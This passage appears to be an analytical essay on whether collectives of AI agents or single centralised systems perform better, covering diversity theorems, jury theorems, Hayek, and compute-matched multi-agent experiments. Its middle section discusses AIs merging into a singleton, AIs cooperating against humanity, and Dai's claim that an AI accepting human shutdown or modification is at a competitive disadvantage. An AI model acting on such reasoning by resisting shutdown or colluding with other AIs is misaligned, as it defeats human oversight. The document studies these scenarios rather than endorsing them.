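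She illustrates the proof with a die whose faces represent six searchers. Fifty throws will almost certainly include every face. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly include the best face at least fifty times, so the best fifty searchers from those throws are fifty copies of one searcher. The theorem compares these two groups of fifty. It doesn't show how an employer should choose among job applicants, because an employer can't hire fifty people from a pool of six.

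Thompson also points out that the simulation doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, since every searcher will get stuck at the second-highest point unless the highest is within a single step. She adds that a program that checked all 2,000 points would find the highest one every time. When she reran the simulation, groups she chose to be as diverse as possible did worse than the median random group. She concludes that the benefit came from randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms.

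According to Grim and colleagues, Page showed in 2015 that the problem with ties is easy to work around, and Kuehn argued in 2017 that the other criticisms do little harm to political theorists' use of the result. Grim and colleagues also say that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones, contrary to Thompson's conclusion about randomness. But *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) rejects Page's reply and, after revising the assumptions to make the comparison fairer, derives a theorem in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* repeats the analysis and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models are not reliable evidence of when it does.

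Grim and colleagues raise probably the most important objection. Because the values on the circle are random, a searcher that does well on one circle has no advantage on the next, so the "best" searchers are merely lucky. When they gave neighbouring points similar values, skill at one problem carried over to others of the same kind, and groups of genuine experts typically beat more diverse groups.

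Some of Thompson's objections matter less for AI agents than for job applicants, because anyone can run fifty copies of a program, and copies that behave identically do repeat each other's mistakes. But Hong and Page compare groups with other groups, not with a single system that has the same resources. A single searcher with all thirty step lengths of a random group of ten would get stuck only where the whole group does. The scores also reflect only where a search ends, although a group that gets stuck later has probably checked more points.

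The best team need not consist of the best individual models, especially if those models resemble each other. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, random groups tend to be more diverse than expert groups when the problem has many misleading partial solutions and there are many possible ways to search. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research in which diversity mattered more than individual ability for estimating a quantity, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. A company might therefore want a mixture of models for forecasting sales and its strongest model for proving theorems.

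### Majority votes

A much older argument for groups, the jury theorem published by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785, doesn't require members to use different methods. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each voter is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of 11 voters is then right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98% of the time. With 101 voters, about 61 vote correctly on average, and chance usually changes this by only five or so, which is rarely enough to lose the majority.

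The theorem has two conditions. The voters must be more accurate than chance. If they are less accurate, adding voters makes the majority worse. When each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority vote of 11 voters is right about 25% of the time, and that of 101 voters about 2%. The voters' errors must also be independent. A thousand copies that always give the same answer are no more accurate than one. Partly shared errors also limit the majority's accuracy. If a shared misconception makes every voter wrong on a fifth of the questions, and each is independently right 75% of the time on the rest, each voter is right 60% of the time overall, but no number of voters can raise the majority above 80%. The overlap between the errors of actual AI models has to be measured.

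The theorem also takes each voter's accuracy as given. If a fixed amount of computing power is divided among 101 voters, each may be less accurate than it would be with more. The vote beats a single system only if that system, using all the computing power, is right less than 98% of the time. If the division pushes each voter's accuracy below 50%, the majority is less accurate than any one of the voters. The single system could also make several independent attempts and take the majority answer.

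Garry Kasparov beat the World Team, an organised crowd of players, at chess in 1999. In 2025, Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, drew with a crowd of more than 143,000 people on Chess.com. The crowd voted on its moves, and each side had a day per move. The pieces started in a shuffled arrangement, which made memorised openings less useful. The crowd got the draw after thirty-two moves by checking Carlsen's king until the same position had occurred three times.

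Choosing a chess move doesn't fit Condorcet's conditions well. There are usually many legal moves, most amateurs probably miss the best one in a difficult position, and many of them fall for the same tempting mistakes. Discussion and expert advice can make voters more accurate but also make their votes less independent.

Neither match gave the two sides equal resources. The crowds had tens of thousands of times as many brains as their opponents, and an equal match would have had to divide one brain's worth of thinking among all the voters. The champions, however, were far more skilled and better prepared than the typical voter. Voters in Carlsen's match could also have used a free phone program that plays better than any human, which no one had in 1999, and no organiser can watch 143,000 people. The crowds lost one match and drew the other despite having far more brainpower. This suggests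 that voting is an inefficient way to use a large number of weak players, but it is little evidence about agents that are all equally strong.

### Knowledge that stays where it is

Voting pools opinions on a question that everyone can see, whereas Hayek's argument for decentralisation is about knowledge that individuals hold separately. Economists such as Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could direct an economy efficiently. Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the board could never get the information. A shipper knows which lorries will return half empty this week, and a shopkeeper knows which spare stock could cover a shortage. This knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" changes constantly, and part of it is skill that its owner can't put into words. Hayek concluded that the person on the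 spot should decide. Prices can then coordinate the decisions. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin economise without needing to know why.

If Hayek is right, the imitation argument fails in practice, because the controller never sees everything the drivers see. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reply that AI changes two of the facts his conclusion depends on. It can turn local and unspoken knowledge into records that are easy to copy, for example by learning from transcripts of how experts work. It can also process far more information than a human head office.

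Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés. Each can put in effort that no contract could specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. They then divide the earnings according to how much each adds to the various partnerships they could form. Someone who owns a café could earn money without the others, so she gets a larger share and has a stronger reason to make the effort. The model compares headquarters owning both cafés with each manager owning her own.

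The comparison depends on λ, the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α, the fraction of the value of that effort that she could realise alone with her own café. Let v be the value of a little more effort when one manager and headquarters run one café. The part of the manager's reward that depends on ownership is λv/6 under central ownership and v/6 + αv/2 if she owns the café. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. Headquarters' own incentive is never weaker when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall. If α is 0.2, the condition holds when coordination makes effort more than 60% more valuable. Central ownership can sometimes be better even when the condition fails.

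Local knowledge reverses this result. If a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge and she can't pass that knowledge on, headquarters can no longer gain from combining one manager with the other's café. Taking ownership away from the managers then only weakens their incentives, so they should own the cafés, as Hayek's argument implies. But if AI can record the knowledge, headquarters can acquire it along with the café, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

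Headquarters must also be able to process the information it receives. If it can coordinate only K of N similar cafés, the sufficient condition becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With twenty-one cafés and α at 0.2, the threshold for λ is 3.66 if headquarters can coordinate seven cafés, but only 1.22 if it can coordinate them all. AI increases K and so makes central ownership more attractive. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe an early example from the 1980s, when headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

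They accept several limits to their argument. AI systems may handle rare situations badly, and signals take time to travel. If headquarters' knowledge becomes easy to copy to the branches, the same logic can favour decentralisation. Machines may also create new situations faster than any fixed model can anticipate them.

The model applies only partly to a contest between a collective and a single decision-maker. Its managers need ownership to motivate them, but the parts of a single decision-maker don't, and neither do separate agents that share a goal. The model's argument about information applies more directly, but is weaker when both sides have equal resources. In the café example, headquarters gets better at processing information while the managers stay the same. A collective with equal computing power would have capable AI at every café, and those agents would keep producing new local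 knowledge. A central controller would have to keep collecting that knowledge, and Hayek's objection would still apply to whatever it had not yet received.

### Will advanced intelligence be social?

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), an essay in *Science*, argues that the picture of one giant mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. Like *AGIs as collectives*, it credits earlier leaps in intelligence to social organisation. Writing, law and bureaucracy coordinated people over periods longer than a lifetime. In the essay's example, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was. The essay predicts that the next leap will come from billions of people and even more AI agents, some of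 which will copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results. It concludes that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents, with defined roles like those in a courtroom, as into the agents themselves.

Their most direct evidence about AI comes from an earlier study of reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering. Evans and colleagues report that two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce something like a debate in their reasoning, raising different viewpoints and checking them against each other. Deliberately strengthening this conversational style showed that it helped cause the models' higher accuracy on hard problems. Models rewarded only for correct answers also became more conversational without any instruction. These results suggest that debate is a useful way to reason, but the debates took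 place inside one model, so the results support a single system with many parts at least as well as a collective of separate agents. The historical argument has a similar weakness. Humans couldn't enlarge their brains or connect them directly, so they became more capable mainly by cooperating, but AI developers can also build larger models.

Petter Holme, who admires Evans's work, objects in his blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* that groups can also be collectively stupid. He cites the diminishing returns of academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't keep growing with numbers. Perhaps, he suggests, collective intelligence once outweighed collective stupidity and produced the knowledge that AI systems learn from, but the two now cancel out, and groups of AI agents would get stuck where people have. Holme says nobody knows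 whether this story or the more optimistic one is true. He also distrusts analogies with human society, because commercial pressure may soon make AI agents very different from people. He warns about promises from people with vested interests. He doesn't name a company, but the *Science* essay lists a Google research team among the affiliations of each of its three authors.

*From AGI to ASI* treats collectives more cautiously, as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues suggest that many AI agents could form a fully automated corporation that can solve problems none of its members could solve alone, as a research institute can take on work that no single scholar could. Agents could also coordinate through auctions and prices, without anyone designing the overall result. However, the main uncertainty they list for this route is that the behaviour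 of such systems is poorly understood.

The same report gives reasons to expect some AI groups to be more centralised than human ones. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because people communicate slowly, whereas an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. Genewein and his colleagues therefore think the useful question is which forms of organisation will arise in which situations. They also describe how a group could keep improving by using the resources it saves through specialisation to grow, since a larger group can support specialities that were not viable before. They note that Albert Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food.

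It is unclear how much of this applies to current AI agents. Genewein and colleagues say that these agents' specialisation is often superficial, because it consists of giving different instructions to the same general-purpose model, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. In human organisations, much of the benefit comes from members who have learned to do different things. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether copies of one language model can get a similar benefit.

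## The view that the winner would be one system with many parts

According to the third position, a decentralised collective and a centralised AI would both develop into one system with many parts. A collective that kept reducing its coordination overhead would become hard to tell apart from a single decision-maker, and a single decision-maker with ten thousand processors would have to divide its work among parts that can't consult each other about everything.

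Beren Millidge's essay *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026) describes how a world of many competing AIs could slowly turn into a world with one. Autarkic agency is the ability to run one's own affairs without outside help. A bacterium has it, but a liver cell depends on the rest of the body for food and protection, which lets it specialise much further. Millidge expects most AI systems to rely on what they have already learned, while a few specialised systems work out new problems from scratch. Few agents would then have humanlike general abilities. They would rely on other systems for more and more of their thinking, and general agency would move up to the larger system they form together.

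### How two AIs could merge

Wei Dai had described a faster route much earlier, in *trade or merge?* (2008). Like two companies, two AIs seeking to cooperate can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things that the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the owners then have to keep checking that the staff serve the company's interests. Two AIs could avoid this continual checking by building a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of theirs, giving it everything they own, and checking it once, while they are building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

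Suppose one AI wants to grow as much wheat as possible and another as much rice as possible. The wheat AI has ten wet fields, which can each produce three tonnes of rice or one tonne of wheat. The rice AI has ten dry fields, which can each produce three tonnes of wheat or one tonne of rice. If each AI farms its own fields, it gets ten tonnes of its crop. If they swapped fields, each would get thirty. But if the wheat AI handed over its fields first, the rice AI could keep all twenty and grow forty tonnes of rice.

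A joint successor removes this risk. It gives a tonne of wheat the weight w and a tonne of rice the weight 1 − w, then plants whatever has the highest total value.

| Arrangement | Wheat (tonnes) | Rice (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Each AI farms its own fields | 10 | 10 |
| The rice AI cheats in a swap | 0 | 40 |
| Successor with w between 1/4 and 3/4 | 30 | 30 |
| Successor with w above 3/4 | 40 | 0 |

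When w is 1/2, a wet field is worth 1.5 planted with rice and 0.5 planted with wheat, so the successor plants rice there and wheat on the dry fields. When w is 0.8, even the wet fields are worth more planted with wheat, so the successor plants wheat everywhere and the rice AI gets nothing. The rice AI would refuse this merger because it can grow ten tonnes on its own.

So the two AIs must be able to check that the successor will pursue the agreed goal, and they must agree on the weights. Weights alone can't produce every reasonable compromise. For example, no value of w makes the successor choose 35 tonnes of wheat and 15 of rice, though at w = 3/4 it would be indifferent between that plan and several others. One participant in the later discussion suggested that the two sides bargain over probabilities and then draw the weights at random. An even chance of w = 0.5 or w = 0.8 gives 35 tonnes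 of wheat and 15 of rice on average.

Wei Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. AIs that couldn't build a joint successor might instead rewrite themselves to share one goal, with a trusted third party verifying that each had done so. This process might end before producing a singleton, because once only two blocs were left, there would be no third party.

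In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai responded to Robin Hanson, who had hoped that AIs would keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect people's property, so that humans could live comfortably in retirement. Dai replied that AIs that can merge don't need laws among themselves. He also argued that an AI must be able to merge to stay competitive. An AI that lets a human shut it down or change it, for example, probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't.

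### When a weighted average isn't acceptable

Two months after his first message, Wei Dai (2008) found cases in which sensible AIs would refuse a merger of this kind. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, he imagined one AI that succeeds only if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and another that succeeds only if at least 60% becomes staples. Both fail if they split the universe equally or destroy each other in a war. A successor that valued both successes equally would pursue whichever goal was more likely to be achieved, even if the difference were tiny. The AI with the less likely goal would foresee this and refuse to merge.

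One commentator proposed that the two AIs toss a coin they both trust, then build a successor that pursues only the winner's goal. Each AI would have about an even chance of success. If each expected a 30% chance of success from fighting, both would also accept an uneven lottery that gave each of them more than 30%.

Dai's other case involves beliefs. Two AIs find a locked safe, and each attempt to open it costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its own guess and expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from either, and spend the dollar elsewhere. Both AIs would therefore rather stay separate.

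Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what a jointly built machine should do when its builders disagree about the facts. He looked for Pareto optimal policies, which can't be improved for one builder without becoming worse for another. A machine following such a policy judges how well an action serves each builder by that builder's own beliefs, and over time it gives more priority to the builder whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

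In the farming example, suppose the weights start out equal, and the rice AI puts the chance of heavy rain each year at 80% while the wheat AI puts it at 40%. After one rainy year, rice has twice the weight of wheat, and after two it has four times the weight, so w is 0.2 and the successor plants only rice. The wheat AI could still have agreed to this at the start, because it thought two rainy years in a row unlikely and expected to gain in the other cases. In effect, the two AIs bet their weights on their forecasts. A merger that starts as a fair compromise can therefore end up serving only one of its founders.

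### Whether AIs could trust a merger

Several people who discussed the 2019 post doubted that advanced AIs would have goals that anyone could write down and average. A neural network may encode its goals in ways that are hard to separate from everything else it has learned. Dai answered that two AIs might still isolate the relevant parts of their networks and train a successor on a weighted average of the outputs. He also expected AIs with separable goals to outcompete the others, because they could merge.

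Checking the successor may be even harder. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a 2023 post, compares AIs that read each other's code to humans trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. A neural network's code consists mostly of billions of numbers, and researchers can interpret only some of what those numbers do. An AI could also show a partner only the code that would win the partner's trust. Greater intelligence helps with both detecting and telling lies, and nobody in the discussion could show which improves faster. Software that can copy itself anywhere may also be able to break an agreement and hide more easily than a person could.

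Even if both sides could check the successor, they would still have to hand over their assets once it existed. A defender of mergers suggested programming the successor so that neither side would gain by holding anything back. He acknowledged assuming that the necessary technology existed.

Another commentator thought bargaining was the greater obstacle, since people often fail to cooperate because they can't agree on how to share the benefits. Dai thought enforcement was the bigger problem. He gave the example of two countries that both know A would have a 90% chance of defeating B in a war that would cost each a trillion dollars. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over B on nine of the ten results. But if nobody could enforce the deal, A would go to war anyway after losing the roll, and B's chance of defeat would rise from 90% to 99%, so B has no reason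 to agree to the roll. A verified successor would solve this, since it would control both sides' resources and neither could go back on the deal.

Robin Hanson, whom Dai was partly answering, found the claim that AI would be vastly better at coordination implausible on its face. In *Why not wait on AI risk*, he also calls it implausible that all advanced AIs would merge into one system and so escape the checks that competition provides. One reader replied by quoting Yudkowsky's prediction that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity. Such cooperation requires much less than a merger, and history provides better evidence for it. One participant noted that groups have often coordinated against less organised outsiders without reaching peace among themselves. They gave the example of European powers, which fought each other constantly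 but still divided up much of Africa and Asia among themselves more or less peacefully.

### Barnett's case for law and trade

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on AI forecasting, accepts that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than people do. But he argues that they won't gain this ability all at once, because coordination is a matter of degree, varies between AIs, and doesn't come automatically with intelligence. He expects people to hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating, and still very far from perfect.

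Until then, he argues, agents will coordinate mostly through law, compromise and trade. These emerge fairly reliably among agents with different goals and different amounts of power, because even a strong agent usually does better under a legal system than through war. A group that coordinates unusually well need not overthrow that system, just as large companies and close-knit families already live under the same laws as everyone else.

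Someone pointed out to Barnett that gradual improvement doesn't prevent sufficiently advanced AIs from eventually acting as one agent. He replied that power would then concentrate gradually too, so people could see the harm coming and pull back. That is a reason for optimism about safety, but it doesn't show that separate agents would persist. In arguing from efficiency, Barnett also compares law with war, whereas Dai compares it with a merger. Courts and contracts use resources every year, while a merger mainly requires one difficult check at the beginning. Law and trade should last for as long as that check is unreliable or takes a great deal of resources, and nobody knows how long that will be.

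Participants also disagreed about whether competition would reward cooperation. One reader noted that in evolution, selfish individuals can spread by benefiting from others' cooperation without cooperating themselves. Dai said he meant only cooperation with a mechanism that makes it mutual. But that leaves the earlier question of whether AIs could build such a mechanism.

### Can a single system explore against its own judgement?

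Millidge thinks better communication and better methods of giving AIs the intended goals should remove most of the coordination failures that now limit the size of organisations. The lasting advantages of decentralisation would then be local information and exploration, which means trying options that are worse on average but occasionally much better.

He expects decentralised agents' advantage in local information to shrink. Large internet companies already plan large areas of economic activity centrally, although he is unsure that central planning could work for a whole economy. Signals would still take time to cross long distances, but a single system could handle this by communicating often within regions and rarely between them, with every region serving the same goals.

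Exploration seems harder to centralise. Big companies rarely create start-ups as successfully as the outside economy does. Millidge argues that managers resist new products that may take customers from the company's existing business, and that founders want larger ownership shares than the company wants to give them. He adds that most good ideas for start-ups look bad at first, so the people pursuing them need years of independence from those who would judge them. A single AI whose parts share its goals would avoid the conflicts over ownership and existing products, but it would still have to decide how long to keep putting resources into ideas that look bad to it.

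Millidge argues that a single system should be able to copy the random variation of evolution fairly easily, because mutations follow simple statistical patterns. Entrepreneurs are harder to imitate. Each one spends years pursuing an idea that others have dismissed, and gets much further than random changes would. A single system could start many internal branches to do the same, but it would have to let them diverge for a long time and then combine what they had learned. If it merged them too early, they would have found little that was new, but if it waited too long, they might no longer want to rejoin. Like the wheat AI and the rice AI, they would then have to negotiate weights with no reason to trust each other.

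A subtler danger is that every branch might explore in the same way. The system chooses what to measure based on its existing beliefs, then uses the measurements to check those beliefs. An evaluator with a blind spot will cancel good projects, and no result will reveal the mistake. Millidge therefore wants the system to push its thinking away from paths it has already taken, and to have several evaluators that really disagree, even about what counts as success.

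The gain from extra evaluators depends on how independent they are. Suppose each evaluator wrongly rejects a certain kind of good idea 20% of the time, and the system pursues any idea that at least one evaluator likes. Five independent evaluators will all reject such an idea only about once in 3,000 cases. If all five make the same errors, they will still reject it 20% of the time. This rule also lets through more bad ideas. If each evaluator wrongly accepts a bad idea 10% of the time, five independent ones will together let through about 41% of the bad ideas.

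Decentralised search wastes effort in a different way, because explorers who don't talk to each other often have the same idea or repeat an experiment that has already failed. Suppose a prize lies at the end of one of a hundred paths, and a hundred explorers each choose a path at random. They will cover only about 63 paths, whereas a planner could send one explorer down each. But if the planner rules out ten paths as hopeless and the prize is on one of them, the planner will never find it, while the uncoordinated explorers still have a 63% chance. In this simple case, the planner does better overall unless there is more than about a 37% chance that the prize is on a path it has ruled out. Explorers who ruled out the same paths would lose their advantage, and explorers with time for a second attempt would do better than 63%.

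Probability theory provides an ideal rule for exploration, which values each experiment for the information it is expected to provide as well as the reward. Calculating it exactly takes far too much computation, and it is ideal only relative to the possibilities its designer thought to include. As a last resort, a system can always add some randomness so that it occasionally takes paths it considers bad, but this is a very inefficient way to search.

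Millidge has no definitive answer, but he leans towards the view that a single system could find methods good enough to beat natural exploration, mainly because engineered systems have so often come to outperform natural ones. This may not carry over well to exploration, because an engineer who improves on a bird's wing knows what flight is, while an explorer often doesn't know what to look for. He also gives the example of fields of identical plants, which are vulnerable to a single parasite but which farmers protect with pesticides instead of diversity. This example has a similar weakness, because the farmer and the chemist are outside the field, whereas a system that had absorbed everything would have nobody outside it to notice the disease.

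He also compares a singleton to a state that the world can enter but never leave. If the comparison holds, the chance of ending up in one can only grow, though it might stay small. This assumes that a singleton wouldn't fall apart, and his own worry about branches that drift away is a reason to doubt that.

### AlphaStar's league and the voices in one model

Millidge's example of exploration inside one design is AlphaStar, a program that Google DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II. Its developers trained hundreds or thousands of agents against each other in a virtual league. An agent that practises against only a few similar opponents can settle on one narrow way of playing that no small change seems to improve. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who only meets opponents who play rock will learn to play paper every time, and will then lose to the first opponent who plays scissors.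 A large and varied league includes opponents that exploit such weaknesses.

AlphaStar's agents competed hard, but their league had one designer and one objective. AlphaStar therefore shows that a central designer can deliberately create useful rivalry. It is weaker evidence about evaluators with blind spots, because a game of StarCraft has a clear winner, and nobody had to judge whether an odd strategy that kept losing might prove valuable twenty years later.

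Diversity can also appear inside a single model. Evans and colleagues based their claim about debates in reasoning models on *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and ordinary models built from the same base models, and used another language model to look for signs of conversation in the written reasoning. On the same problem, after adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to change perspective. In one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five distinct voices, including a sceptical one that kept rechecking the assumptions.

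To test whether this style helps, Kim and colleagues used a smaller model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. They found an internal feature that is active when people express surprise in conversation, such as by saying "Oh!", and artificially strengthened it while the model solved arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, while weakening the feature reduced it to 23.8%. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its results nearly six more times per problem, so part of the improvement may come from checking rather than from a variety of viewpoints.

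They also trained very small models on these simple puzzles and rewarded them only for correct answers in the right format. Models that had first seen examples of dialogue improved faster than models that had seen the same problems solved in a single voice. With one model, the dialogue group reached 40% accuracy after 150 steps, while the other group stayed at around 18%. With another model, a version without any such examples eventually caught up.

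It is unclear how much the voices resemble a group. In transcripts of real debates, the same judging model matched words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining such a discussion. Under the definitions used here, the system is clearly a single decision-maker. One network writes every voice, and each voice can read everything the others have written, so they can share information without sending messages. Anything the network has never learned is missing from every voice. The experiments compared reasoning with and without internal debate, but they didn't compare internal debate with separate agents using the same number of tokens.

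### Could the single system ever lose?

The owner of a data centre might let a thousand agents control their own machines, trade and compete with each other. If they beat a rigidly planned rival, someone could still claim a victory for centralisation because one owner chose the arrangement. But if a single system may have any internal organisation, the third position is true by definition, whatever the result. Bostrom's term "singleton" is almost as broad as this use of "single system".

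The third position is testable only if it has a rule for when the parts belong to one system. A practical rule is that a part and the centre form a single system if, when they disagree, the centre can stop the part, change it or merge it with others without the part resisting. This holds even if the part otherwise works freely. To the extent that parts can refuse, the system is a collective.

Under this rule, the claim is that a system whose centre can overrule every part will do at least as well as a group with equal resources in which nobody has that power. The imitation argument seems to guarantee this, because the centre could choose never to intervene. But the centre may misjudge when to intervene. An owner who would have closed the bacteria laboratories after the 1954 ulcer study could promise to leave every laboratory alone for thirty years. If the promise binds her, the laboratories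 are a collective for that time. If it doesn't, the bacteria work survives only as long as she keeps choosing not to act on the evidence. So the power to intervene helps only if the wasted work she prevents outweighs the discoveries she cuts off.

Dai's argument also predicts that separate agents will increasingly give up their separate goals as it becomes easier for AIs to verify each other's commitments. AIs that could check each other reliably and still preferred contracts to mergers would be evidence against this. Nobody can observe that choice yet, because current AIs can't merge in Dai's sense.

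The claim about the power to overrule would be easier to test. An experimenter could give two organisations the same models and budget, let the centre cancel branches in only one of them, and set both to work on problems where the early evidence is misleading. The result would probably depend on how often the early evidence misleads, as it did for the planner with a hundred paths.

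## Whether dividing a fixed amount of thinking among agents helps

Researchers have run many tests of the simpler question of whether several language-model agents answer better than one agent with the same total budget. Early results often favoured the groups, but the groups had usually used more compute. K agents that talk for T rounds make about K × T model calls, so five agents make about fifteen calls in three rounds. Researchers often compared such a group with a single greedy call, in which the model always picks the most probable next token.

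The number of calls understates the gap, because agents in a debate also read each other's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi expresses the tokens a debate uses as a number of independent attempts at the question. If the answer makes up a fraction r of the tokens in one attempt, and every agent reads the others' latest answers before replying, then K agents debating for T rounds use as many tokens as KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r attempts. With r at one half and three rounds, five agents use as many tokens as 35 attempts and twenty agents use as many as 440, so four times as many agents use more than twelve times as many tokens.

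A fair test must give the single agent the same resources as the group. The simplest way is self-consistency voting, in which the model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and a program picks the most common answer. No attempt reads another, so comparing a debate with a vote isolates what the discussion adds, even though the attempts could be called a small group and a collective could use the same method.

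Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites an experiment by Choi and colleagues on fourteen combinations of model and test. On average, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a vote over five agents' opening answers was right 74.7% of the time, and a debate among the five agents was right 71.5% of the time. The agents wrote their opening answers before any discussion, so the vote used only part of the debate's computation. The gain over a single attempt therefore came from having five attempts, and the discussion then lost some of it.

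### Why messages can't add information

Tran and Kiela use the data processing inequality to argue that a single agent should do at least as well as a group with an equal budget. Let Y be the correct answer, and let C be everything the single agent has in front of it, including its own earlier reasoning. Let M be the messages that agents in a group pass to each other. The group computes M from C, perhaps with some random choices, so M can depend on the answer only through C. Mutual information, written I(Y; C), is the average amount by which seeing C reduces uncertainty about Y. The inequality is

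I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

To see why it holds, imagine a reader who has both C and M. She learns nothing about Y from M that she couldn't get from C, so her total information about Y is I(Y; C). She could also read M first, which gives her I(Y; M), and then learn whatever C adds, which is I(Y; C | M). The total is the same either way, so I(Y; C) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M). The last term is the information about Y that the messages left out, and it can't be negative.

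Suppose the answer is one of four equally likely towns, and the context identifies which one, so it carries two bits of information about the answer. If an agent reports only that the town is in the north, where two of the four are, its message carries one bit, and a second agent that sees only this message will guess correctly half the time.

Tran and Kiela also derive a version for error rates, which applies the imitation argument about the delivery vans to text. An agent with the whole context could write the group's messages itself, so the lowest possible error rate with the context is no higher than with only the messages.

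The argument depends on the single agent having the whole context and being able to use all of it. If a member of the group has evidence that the single agent lacks, the messages no longer depend on C alone and the inequality doesn't apply. The single agent may also have the whole context but overlook part of it, as language models often do with long texts. The inequality compares the messages with the full context, so it gives no guarantee when a model effectively uses only a damaged version of it.

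Having the information needed for an answer is also different from working the answer out. The question "what is 4,871 × 6,203?" contains all the necessary information, yet a model that writes out the intermediate products will probably do better than one that answers at once. Messages between agents might help in the same way, as working notes. The inequality therefore can't show whether one agent uses a thousand tokens better than five agents use two hundred each.

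### Tran and Kiela's experiment

Tran and Kiela tested four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used "multi-hop" questions, whose answers require several linked facts, such as the birthplace of the director of the film that won a certain prize. The questions came from two sets, FRAMES and MuSiQue. From MuSiQue they used only questions with four links.

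They compared the single agent with five group designs. In the sequential design, workers handle the steps of a plan one after another. In the subtask design, workers handle roughly independent parts at the same time. The roles design has two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. In the debate design, two agents answer and then criticise each other, and in the ensemble design, several workers answer independently and a judge picks one answer. The members of each group divide one thinking budget among them. The figures are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over all models and both question sets:

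| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

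From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent has the highest average, although many of the differences are within statistical error. Its lead over the best group shrinks from three points at 1,000 tokens to 0.3 at 10,000. The single agent gains almost nothing from tokens beyond 1,000, while the ensemble's workers keep improving until each has enough for a full line of reasoning. This suggests that dividing the budget does the most harm when it is enough for one good attempt but not for several.

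At 100 tokens, most of the groups beat the single agent. Tran and Kiela argue that neither a single agent nor a group can reason usefully with so few tokens. Most of the reversal came from the Gemini models on FRAMES. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the sequential group scored 65.4% and the single agent 36.8%, while with Qwen3 the scores were 19.8% and 19.1%. Tran and Kiela could control Gemini's thinking only approximately, and a group makes several calls, so the Gemini groups probably did more thinking than their nominal budget allowed. Averaged over all six budgets, debate scores 0.2 points higher than the single agent, but without the 100-token runs it scores 1.4 points lower.

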